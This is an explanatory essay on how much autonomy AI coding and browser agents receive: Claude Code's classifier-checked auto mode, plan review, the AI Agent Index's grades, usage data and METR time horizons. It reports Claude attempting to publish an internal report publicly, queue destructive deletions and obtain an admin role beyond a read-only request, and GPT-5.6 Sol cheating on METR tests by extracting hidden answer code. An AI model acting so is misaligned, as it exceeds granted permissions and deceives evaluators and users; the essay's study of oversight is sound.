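Even with such a low false-alarm rate, about four in five of the commands the classifier blocks would be harmless, because harmless commands far outnumber harmful ones. This is tolerable because the agent usually needs only one more attempt to continue after a false alarm. A person answering all 10,000 requests at five seconds each would need almost 14 hours.

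The classifier still offers no guarantee. If it catches each dangerous command with a probability of 89%, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten gets through is

1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 69%

If any one of those commands could delete a company's only copy of its data, a filter this good is not enough. The company would need to block the agent's access to the data or keep a backup.

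### Auto mode becomes the default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Auto mode remained optional for Enterprise customers, developers using Anthropic's API, and people using Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Users who had already chosen a different mode kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch.

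Those exceptions soon ended. Anthropic says that since 28 September, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code have started in auto mode on every plan and provider unless someone has configured another mode. Manual mode is still the default for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law, and for scripts that run Claude Code with nobody present. In those scripts, the harness blocks any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for that approval.

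In an ordinary session, a person still writes the request and starts the work, and the model still picks the steps and decides when to stop. The new default changes who permits the actions, though the model itself may be the same. On Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, the session moves from level 5, where the computer acts if a person approves, to about level 7, where it acts and then reports. Cihon and colleagues found that developers tend to keep default oversight settings, so the change probably affects far more sessions than an optional feature would.

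The new default also gives Claude a little more say over the goal. Anthropic says that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Claude therefore decides more of the details that the user left open, and the user may not find out about those choices until the end.

But switching from bypass mode to auto mode reduces the agent's autonomy, because a classifier now checks actions that nobody checked before. At Gusto, which adopted auto mode to stop its engineers from turning the checks off, the classifier has blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May.

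### Reviewing plans and interrupting

Some people accept that approving each command works badly and argue that users should never have been asked to do it. They think the user should instead approve the plan at the start, watch the work and interrupt if it goes wrong.

There is some evidence that people review plans more critically than individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In plan mode, Claude studies the code and proposes changes, and normally can't edit anything until the user agrees. The user reviews one plan instead of a hundred commands, and is well placed to judge whether it describes the change they wanted. A user who asked for three failing tests to pass can easily spot a plan to rewrite the tests instead of fixing the code.

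People also reject plans because they prefer a different design or forgot to mention something, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they noticed a danger. Anthropic's tester study covered only single commands, so it doesn't measure how many people would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

Many dangerous steps wouldn't appear in a plan. Anthropic describes three actions that the classifier stopped inside the company. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed other training jobs. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing records and Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control. In the first case, a user could have approved a sensible plan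 without knowing what Claude would do when the upload failed.

Reviewing a plan gives a person more control over what the agent is trying to do than approving commands does, but it can't replace a check on individual actions. Claude Code already combines the two. When a user approves a plan, the first option offered normally starts the work in auto mode, where a classifier checks the commands.

Interrupting an agent works for mistakes that develop slowly. If the agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, a user who is watching can stop it and restore the old version. But no user can react in time to stop a command that deletes a database in half a second, and a user who has set a goal and gone to bed isn't there to stop anything.

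Human approval still makes sense for a few actions that are both serious and hard to undo. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with auto mode available. The testers' 17% early in their sessions suggests that even a rare request may not get careful attention, so each one should go to someone who knows the system and can tell what the command would do.

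OpenAI (2026) describes using Codex internally with less reliance on approving each action. Administrators require the sandbox, and employees can't turn it off. Codex can reach familiar websites freely but needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and the reviewer agent handles requests to leave the sandbox. Codex also logs what the user asked for, what the agent did and which actions were approved. When a security alert goes off, another AI system analyzes those logs for the security team, who can then tell an honest mistake from something worse. This happens after the action has run, so the logs help most with damage that can still be repaired.

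## Where do products on the market sit by design?

Anthropic and OpenAI explain in detail what Claude Code and Codex can do without asking the user. Many companies publish much less, so their products are hard to compare. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) compiles public information on 30 leading AI agents and grades their autonomy from L1 to L5, on a scale that names each level for the user's role. Feng is also the scale's lead author, so surprising grades probably don't come from misreading it.

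### Which products the Index covers

The researchers began with 95 candidates, found mainly by asking AI research tools for significant agents. To be included, a product had to work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own toward a high-level goal, be able to change things on a computer, and handle new tasks that were loosely specified. It also had to be important by some measure, such as having 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. It had to be publicly available and usable for general work without programming skills.

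"Little oversight" meant at least L2, where the user and the agent plan and do the work together. This excluded products that never go beyond L1, such as plain chatbots and the autocomplete in code editors. The Index also left out GitHub Copilot as a coding-only product, but included Claude Code because people can use it for other tasks. Because the least autonomous products are missing, an average of the Index's grades would make AI products on the market as a whole look more autonomous than they are.

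The threshold is also loose. Staufer and colleagues explain it with a description from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, of a system that does most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions. They treat this description as equivalent to L2, but an agent that fits it could just as well be L3 or L4. The AI Agent Index also includes ordinary ChatGPT, graded L1 to L2. The annotators of its *ChatGPT* entry noted that ChatGPT always returns to the user for further instructions, and they listed only text and images as its output. That makes it close to the plain chatbots that the inclusion rules exclude.

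Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, using documentation, websites and demos. They sometimes opened an account to look at the interface, but they didn't test how the agents behaved. They invited the companies to correct the entries but got substantive comments on only four of the 30. The Index describes the products as they stood on 31 December 2025.

### Grades by type of product

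The Index includes 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms. Staufer and colleagues place chat assistants such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT at L1 to L3, because each carries out one set of actions and then waits for the next prompt. They place browser agents, which click and type on web pages for the user, at L4 to L5. They rate enterprise platforms, which let a business build its own agents, at L1 to L2 while someone is designing an agent and at L3 to L5 once the agent is running.

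Some products fall well outside the range for their type. The ordinary assistant from Perplexity, an AI search company, is at L2, but its Deep Research feature, which searches many sources and writes a report, is at L5. Both count as chat. Claude Code, also classified as chat, ranges from L1 to L4. OpenAI's Atlas is graded L2 to L4, mostly below the range for browser agents, its category.

The two grades for enterprise platforms measure different activities. The lower grade is for how much AI helps a person build an agent, and eight of the 13 platforms offer this help. The higher grade is for the finished agent at work, so deploying an agent doesn't raise its grade from L1 to L5.

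The higher grade can also be misleading. Staufer and colleagues describe these platforms as typically workflow builders in which a model acts within some steps. The designer chooses the triggers, permitted actions and limits beforehand. A deployed agent might therefore get L5 because nobody is present when it runs, even though prewritten code determines most of its steps. Deployment doesn't always remove the user, however. According to the AI Agent Index's *Zapier Agents* entry, agents on Zapier, which connects business software, run in the background at L3 to L4 and contact the user when they meet an obstacle or ambiguity.

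### Three products by the five decisions

Staufer and colleagues examined one product of each type more closely. ChatGPT Agent worked on websites for the user from inside a chat. Comet, Perplexity's web browser, has an assistant that can operate it. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, offers Breeze agents that work with a company's customer records.

| Decision | ChatGPT Agent | Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
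|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the goal | User, in a prompt | User, in a query | Business user, by filling in a prompt template |
| Starts a turn | User, or a timer for repeated tasks | User | A person in a chat, or a change in the company's data |
| Picks the next step | Model, though the user can take over | Model | Model, from the tools the business provides |
| Permits an action | User for purchases and some other steps | User for logins and purchases | User by default; nobody in some background workflows |
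| Decides that the work is finished | Model, unless the user stops it | Model, unless the user stops it | Model or the surrounding workflow, with no documented stop control |

The annotators rated ChatGPT Agent L2 to L4 because of three features. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, the user could take over the browser and hand it back (L2), and the agent could ask for feedback (L3) and in some cases carry on if the user didn't reply (L4). All three could occur in one task. If asked to order groceries, for example, the agent would stop at the shop's login page for the user to type a password. It might then ask which brand of coffee to buy and choose one itself if the user didn't answer. At the checkout it would wait for the user again. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the system took no screenshots while the user had control, so the model didn't see the password.

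Comet seemed to leave the user less to do. In the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry, the annotators found no real opportunity to take over or give feedback while it worked. They couldn't decide between L4 and L5 because they had never seen it ask for approval.

Perplexity had already added approval requests before the Index's cutoff. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, a November 2025 article from India's institute of chartered accountants, describes how Comet pauses for explicit permission before logging in or making a purchase. Comet also began asking users whether they wanted to browse themselves, let it browse once, or authorise it to step in whenever it identified an opportunity. Under the last option, the user types an ordinary query and Comet determines whether to act on it, so the user hands over part of the decision to start. The Index's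 annotators may have seen an older version, or may never have reached a login or checkout.

Breeze has the widest gap between its usual and its most autonomous setup. The person creating an agent decides whether its actions need approval, and by default they do. But an agent that starts automatically can run in a background workflow without approval, and the Index grades this setup L5. HubSpot explains in its developer documentation that an agent's tools are custom workflow actions, which developers can offer to both agents and fixed workflows. The same tool might therefore run because a model chose it or because a fixed sequence reached that step. Later, in March 2026, HubSpot released approval controls for the tools that agents use on customer records, according to Rework's *Before You Turn on HubSpot's Breeze Agents* (2026).

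### Approving, intervening and stopping

The Index also counts the controls that the 30 products offer. The groups overlap, so the numbers don't add up to 30.

| What the researchers found | Products |
|---|---|
| Command-line tools that ask before sensitive actions, such as editing files | 3 |
| Browser agents that ask only before high-risk steps, such as payments | 4 |
| A mode for watching critical actions as they happen | 5 |
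| Little or no chance for the user to steer during a run | 5 |
| Enterprise agents that events can start and that then run with no person involved | 6 |
| Detailed records of actions, with the model's reasoning visible | 10 |
| A documented way to pause or stop | 20 |
| Autonomous operation with no documented way to stop | 4 |

The last group consists of HubSpot Breeze, Alibaba's MobileAgent, IBM's watsonx and the workflow automation tool n8n. Their customers may still have a way to stop an agent, because the researchers could count only what the companies had published. They found no information for 227 of the Index's 1,350 fields.

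Some enterprise platforms also let a customer stop agents only by halting all of them at once or withdrawing the deployment. A company whose sales agent started emailing the wrong customers might have to shut down its billing and support agents too.

Stopping an agent and steering it are different controls. Staufer and colleagues say users can't easily steer Comet while it is running, but they note in its entry that users can pause or stop it at any time. A user who sees Comet comparing the wrong flights can stop the run and write a better request. A ChatGPT Agent user could instead open the right page and let the agent continue from there, which keeps more of the work already done.

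### Do the grades hold up?

The Index's annotation guide defines an L5 agent as one that gives its user no way to be involved, while Feng and colleagues' original definition allows an activity log and an emergency off switch. Under either definition, an agent that waits for permission before paying is L4, because its user acts as an approver. The Index rates browser agents L4 to L5, even though it reports that four of them ask the user before steps such as payments and logins. Comet was also L4 once Perplexity introduced approval requests in November 2025, at least until the user gave it standing permission. Breeze's L5 rating has the same problem, because it applies only after a customer removes the default approval.

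Feng and colleagues had earlier given a much lower grade, L2, to OpenAI's Operator, which could also work on websites for a user. OpenAI later merged Operator into ChatGPT Agent, whose range of L2 to L4 helps explain the disagreement. A user who hands over a shopping task and returns only to confirm the payment is an approver, but becomes a collaborator if they take the mouse halfway through to choose a delivery slot. An assessor who looks at what the user *can* do will give a lower grade than one who looks at what the agent requires the user to do.

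The researchers graded chat assistants at L1 to L3 and deployed enterprise agents at L3 to L5, but this gap is probably exaggerated because they graded the two on different kinds of use. For platforms that build agents, they assessed the most capable agent a customer could readily set up, while the grades for chat assistants mostly reflect ordinary conversation.

The evidence for browser agents is also thin. The group has only five products, and Atlas is mostly below the group's range. Staufer and colleagues cite Comet and Browser Use to show that browser agents allow little intervention, but the AI Agent Index website lists Browser Use as an enterprise product.

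As with AlphaGo and Claude on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, a product's autonomy grade is a weak indicator of its risk. A mistake by Perplexity's Deep Research, graded L5, spoils a report, while a mistake by Comet, graded L4, could result in an unwanted purchase. The Index is most reliable in showing that an ordinary chat leaves more decisions to the user than an agent that browses or runs in the background, and less reliable on exactly how many levels separate them.

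### Ten products in December 2026

OpenAI has already withdrawn two of the Index's products. It directs ChatGPT Agent users to ChatGPT Work, a part of ChatGPT for longer tasks. According to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working and moved Atlas's browsing features into ChatGPT and Codex.

Their replacement has changed quickly as well. ChatGPT Work has a cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers instead of the user's. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* told users to use it only on public websites that didn't require a sign-in or payment. By late November, OpenAI had extended it to supported sites where users sign in, and ChatGPT could make a booking or payment on some of them after asking the user. A July assessment would have badly understated what the product could do by then.

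The table compares current products by their default and highest settings. Most rows follow the makers' documentation. The rows for Deep Research and Breeze rely mainly on the Index's 2025 records, and the autocomplete row describes how such tools generally work.

| Product | Default setting | Highest available setting | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code autocomplete, as in GitHub Copilot | The programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion | Same | Typing | The suggestion appears |
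| ChatGPT, in Chat | Answers and waits | Same | A message, or a timer the user sets | The reply |
| Perplexity Deep Research | Works without consulting the user | Same | A question | The finished report |
| Claude Code | A second model reviews riskier actions | Almost no checks | A message, timer or event | Claude's reply, or a second model's verdict on a goal |
| Codex | Works in the project folder and asks before going beyond it | Full access, with no approval | A message or timer | Codex's reply, its own verdict on a goal, or a token budget |
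| ChatGPT Work, with cloud browser | Asks before each new website and each consequential action | Opens any website, but still asks before consequential actions | A message | The result, with pauses for sign-in or confirmation |
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | Pause at actions that need approval | Act without pausing where the user's app permissions allow it | A timer, or an event in Gmail, Slack or GitHub | An end condition, or the user |
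| Comet | Asks before taking over a query, and before logins and purchases | Acts without confirmation | A query | Comet finishes, or the user stops it |
| HubSpot Breeze | Asks for approval | Runs in the background without approval | A message or a change in data | The run finishes |
| OpenClaw | Follows the user's checklist | Rewrites its own checklist | A message or timer | The model ends each wake-up; the user ends the schedule |

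Three of the ten products have no higher autonomy setting. The other seven each span a range of levels, so a single grade for any of them would describe how only some people use it.

Claude Code's range of autonomy has hardly changed since the Index graded it. But auto mode is now the default, so a new user starts much closer to the top, an important change that the range doesn't show.

### From the default to the highest setting

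Users of ChatGPT's cloud browser can turn off approval requests for opening new websites, but not for actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something. By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a new website. Users can instead have it check each address and ask only if one looks unsafe, or they can allow every site, which OpenAI advises against.

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to compare hotel prices on four new websites and book the cheapest room as a guest. With the default setting, the user would get five approval requests, one for each website and one for the booking. If they had already allowed every site, they would get only the booking request. The user is an approver in both cases, so the grade stays at L4 even with fewer interruptions.

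The confirmation before a booking is the more important protection, but OpenAI doesn't say whether a fixed rule or the model's less reliable judgement triggers it.

The highest autonomy setting in some other products removes approval altogether. Anthropic's Chrome extension lets Claude work in the user's own browser. The *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes a manual setting, an auto mode in which safety checks review every action, and "Skip all approvals", in which Claude acts without asking and without automatic checks. The safety checks make auto mode use more of the customer's usage allowance than the other two settings. An earlier version, the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, also mentions certain websites where Claude needs approval for every action.

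Companies can make the highest autonomy setting harder to reach. In the ChatGPT desktop app, OpenAI always offers the mode that asks for approval. To use automatic review or full access, the user must first enable it in the settings, which adds it to a menu, and then select it there. Enabling a mode doesn't change existing chats. The extra step makes full access harder to turn on by accident, though it won't stop someone who wants it.

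An employer can also limit how much autonomy users can give a product. Perplexity's *Managing Comet Assistant permissions* explains that an organisation's administrators can remove the "Always Allow" option, turn off Comet's control of the browser, or limit it to reading on particular websites. The highest available setting therefore depends on the account as well as the product. A person could let Comet shop freely at home but be unable to have it fill in a form at work.

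Settings with the same name can give AI systems different amounts of autonomy in different products. Open WebUI's *Approvals, plan mode, and review*, the documentation for a chat interface that works with many models, describes an "auto" mode that lets the model read files and search the web freely but requires the user's approval before it edits a file or runs a command. Claude Code's auto mode normally edits files and runs commands without asking the user. Someone who switched from Open WebUI to Claude Code and relied on the name could give the model far more freedom than they intended.

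### Work that starts without a message

ChatGPT users can let it start work without a new message, even if they never change an approval setting. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks that run on a timer, at most once an hour on paid plans, and tasks that respond to a new email, a Slack message or activity on GitHub. Pro subscribers can have 15 active tasks. If all of them ran hourly, ChatGPT would start 360 runs a day. Events can start up to 720 more.

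These tasks often have less freedom than their number suggests. A task may have to wait for the user's approval before it sends a message or changes data in another application. A monitoring task, such as one that watches for a parcel's delivery, can stop by itself when it meets its end condition. ChatGPT may also pause inactive tasks. For businesses, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that collects figures every Friday, writes a summary and shares the report with a team.

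A person usually sets up these tasks, with one exception. ChatGPT may create a weekly task that reports on a user's finances when they connect a bank or other financial account. OpenAI chose the goal and schedule of this task, and the user can pause or delete it only after ChatGPT has created it.

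## How much autonomy do people give these products in use?

A product's settings show how much autonomy users could give it, but many may never use the highest settings. The fullest public evidence on what users do is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on two sources of data. The first is whole Claude Code sessions, which let Anthropic measure how long the agent worked and when people stepped in. The second is a sample of tool calls from agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. This sample covers many more kinds of work but shows only one action at a time.

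### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic measured turn duration, which is how long Claude works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months.

Only the longest turns changed much in length. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests that the mix of work changed because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February and people went back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks.

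Turn duration is a rough measure of autonomy because it also depends on how fast the model and its tools run. Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates text 2.5 times as quickly, which could cut a 45-minute turn to as little as 18 minutes, even though the person has handed over just as many decisions. Waiting half an hour for a slow test suite makes a turn longer without the agent deciding anything more.

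### From approving to interrupting

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the product around ten times.

Anthropic's explanation for both trends is that experienced users still supervise Claude, but in a different way. Someone who approves every action has already had a chance to stop Claude, so they rarely need to interrupt, while someone who lets it run steps in when it goes wrong.

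That is plausible, but the data fit other explanations too. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And an interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes people missed. In a later Anthropic test, people who approved actions one by one missed most of the dangerous commands, but the February study has no comparable test of people who watch and interrupt.

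### Why Claude stops, and why people stop it

Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and on the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons, using 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
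| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords, keys or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
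| To get approval before acting | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

Only the last reason in Claude's column is about permission. An agent repairing the three failing tests might stop to ask whether to correct the code or update a test that looks out of date, which lets the user make a decision about the goal. If it stops because it has no password for the test database, trusting it more wouldn't help. In the largest group of interruptions, too, people were telling Claude something it didn't know or correcting something it had got wrong.

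Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as plan mode affect how often it stops. Claude stops to consult people more often on harder work, but the rate doesn't measure whether it consults them when it should.

### A million tool calls from other companies' agents

Anthropic's second source was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers using its API, which lets developers build on its models. In 73% of the calls, a person appeared to be involved in some way. In 80%, the agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

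People had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Anthropic notes that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar calls. High autonomy often went with low risk. Routine system checks during heartbeat wake-ups like OpenClaw's scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The riskiest groups included code that secretly steals access keys, though Anthropic believes many of these were security tests.

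Because Anthropic sampled tool calls and not whole runs, long runs count for more. If jobs of type *i* have *n*ᵢ runs with *c*ᵢ tool calls each, their expected share of the sample is

*n*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σⱼ *n*ⱼ*c*ⱼ

Suppose one coding agent makes 500 tool calls while repairing a program, and 100 customer service agents make five each. Coding would account for half the tool calls but only one of the 101 runs. Software engineering's share of agent deployments could therefore be far below half.

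The 0.8% figure also means something different for a whole run. If every call had that chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, a run of 100 calls would include at least one irreversible action with a probability of

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

Real runs won't follow this formula, because an agent that sends emails takes many irreversible actions and one that reads code may take none. But the formula shows how irreversible actions can make up a small share of calls and still occur in a large share of runs. Irreversible actions aren't necessarily harmful, since a company presumably wanted to send most of the emails its customers receive.

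Claude did the scoring, and Anthropic checked the results by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for instance when an agent was only analysing a message that a person had written. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. The figures could also be too low, since a customer's staff may review an agent's work later in a system Anthropic can't observe. Even if the 73% figure is correct, it doesn't mean that people approved 73% of the actions, because "involved in some way" is a much looser standard than approval.

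### Agents that stop after a few steps

Companies that build agents for their own staff and customers often give them less autonomy. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Sixty of these included an answer about how many steps the agent took before a person intervened. The number was at most ten in 68% of those systems and fewer than five in 47%.

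The 68% is based on 60 answers, so even with a random sample the margin of error would be about 12 points either way. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited people through their professional networks, conferences and an online course. They warn against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Their interviews with 20 teams better explain the limits. Sixteen teams used structured workflows. One team's insurance-approval agent always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and identifies risks in that order, but it completes each step by itself. Another team's agent suggests repairs to live computer systems, and engineers carry them out. Only one team let an agent explore without constraints, and that agent ran in a sandbox with rigorous automated checks.

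The teams limited their agents mainly because they couldn't rely on them or quickly check their work. A coding agent can run tests, but a mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may go unnoticed until the company loses money or a patient waits too long for approval. People in other fields may therefore not use agents the way programmers use Claude Code.

An agent limited to ten steps can still do useful work. The repair in Anthropic's example took four model calls, including the final report. Fifteen of the 20 systems could also run in the background, and some processed requests overnight, though someone had to handle the output in the morning.

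### Longer runs, and a lot of waiting

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* provides an outside check on Anthropic's turn durations with Claude Code data from Jellyfish's customers up to late April 2026. Jellyfish sells software that measures engineering teams' productivity, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies that agents' work is worth measuring.

| Length of run | Minutes |
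|---|---|
| Median | 1 |
| 95th percentile | 8 |
| 99th percentile | 27 |
| 99.9th percentile | 94 |

Jellyfish's median is consistent with Anthropic's 45 seconds but is weak evidence for it, because Jellyfish's formula adds one minute to every duration, so no run can measure less than a minute. Jellyfish's longest runs were about twice as long as Anthropic's, but they came from a later period and different users, and Jellyfish counts idle time.

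An agent can run unattended for a long time while making few decisions. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish Research found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests and deployment to finish. Another was repeating a scheduled check every ten minutes without producing anything.

Jellyfish reports that the longest turns produced about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as turns below the 90th percentile in length. But the longest turns lasted more than an hour and a half, while most of the others lasted a few minutes at most, so the agents probably made fewer commits per minute. Jellyfish also found that people were active for no more than 30% of the time in 83% of the longest turns, but in only 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. Some of that difference arises because typing a prompt takes up a smaller share of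 a longer turn. A minute of typing is half the total time if the agent then works for one minute, and about 1% if it works for 94.

### What METR's time horizon measures

People often compare these durations with METR's time horizons, which are much longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR produces them. It pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages their successful times. For tasks without reliable timings it uses estimates. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to how long the task takes a person. If *t* is the human time, *h* the 50% time horizon and *b* the steepness of the curve, the predicted success rate is

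*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

The horizon therefore measures difficulty, and METR explicitly says it is not how long the model can run by itself.

Jellyfish cites METR's trend and concludes that agents will be able to run for as long as four hours on one task by the end of 2026. This treats METR's time horizon as an agent's running time, a mistake METR warns against. An agent with a four-hour horizon might need much less than four hours, because METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

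The gap between the two measures looks much smaller when both are expressed in human working time. If Claude worked five times as fast as a person, a factor chosen only for illustration, a 42-minute turn would contain three and a half hours of human work. That is not far below the horizon of nearly five hours that METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, the model Anthropic used for comparison. The median turn would contain less than four minutes of human work.

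METR's estimates have since risen steeply and become much less certain.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026, counting cheating as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out attempts with cheating | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can measure |
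| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | About a working week | Most human times are estimates |

The Opus figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally because the test has few very long tasks. METR (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. R&D World reports the 71-hour variant and METR's view that none of the three estimates is a robust measurement. For questions of autonomy, it makes sense to count cheating as failure, because a user who comes back to find that an agent has tricked the tests still has broken code.

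*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's newest results, which come from a new set of longer tasks. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The models did worse when success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design tests for its own research, and its staff found none of the designs good enough.

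The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

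### Can models handle more autonomy than people give them?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. None of its three main pieces of evidence settles the question.

First, the longest turns lengthened steadily instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a model. Better models alone should have caused jumps, so users were probably also learning to trust the models they already had. But Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which blurs sudden changes, and it was improving the Claude Code software at the same time. In Jellyfish's data, the longest turns did jump with Opus 4.7, going above 150 minutes soon after its release before settling near 90, within the range for the previous model.

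Anthropic also found that its own staff intervened less often between August and December 2025, with the average falling from 5.4 to 3.3 times per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 during those months, so staff may have intervened less because the model needed less help. In that case, autonomy was keeping up with capability, and the figures aren't evidence of a gap between them.

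Anthropic also compares METR's five hours with Claude Code's 42 minutes. It concedes that the two aren't directly comparable but thinks that together they suggest people give models less freedom than they could handle. Much of the gap comes from the difference in units and from METR's success rate, since few people would leave an agent alone with work it fails half the time.

Metavert reports that METR's May 2026 summary of the best public models gave a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only about 1.5 hours at 80%. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to those two points gives a rough estimate of the horizon at higher success rates.

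| Required success rate | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | About 27 minutes |
| 95% | About 9 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and METR says it would need many more tasks to measure very high success rates accurately. Even so, a user who needs an agent to succeed 19 times out of 20 can give it much less additional autonomy than the 12-hour figure implies.

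Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the company's researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports OpenAI's estimate that agents do three days of work for each day a human researcher does. The estimate measures the volume of work, and people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

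In November, OpenAI's follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), examined where its agents do well and badly. They finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on model training but failed at 75% of complex programming jobs on inference software, which runs finished models.

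Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a real task can be before success falls below 80%. Faisal reports the estimates as about 16 minutes of human work at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam was criticising forecasts of AI progress, but his argument also weakens any case for an overhang that relies on METR's tests.

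But failure on a delegated task isn't always a sign of too much autonomy. Some research tasks may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses, and others fail because the person left out something the agent needed. A researcher may be happy to delegate a task with a 46% chance of success if checking the result takes two minutes and a failure does little harm. Quality is a separate problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

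A company could test the claim directly by randomly assigning similar tasks to an agent that works alone and to the same agent with its usual supervision, then comparing how many results people accept, how long they spend on repairs and how much damage occurs. Equal results would be evidence of the overhang. Worse results from the unsupervised agent would count against the claim, as would finding that most interruptions had corrected errors the agent wouldn't have noticed.

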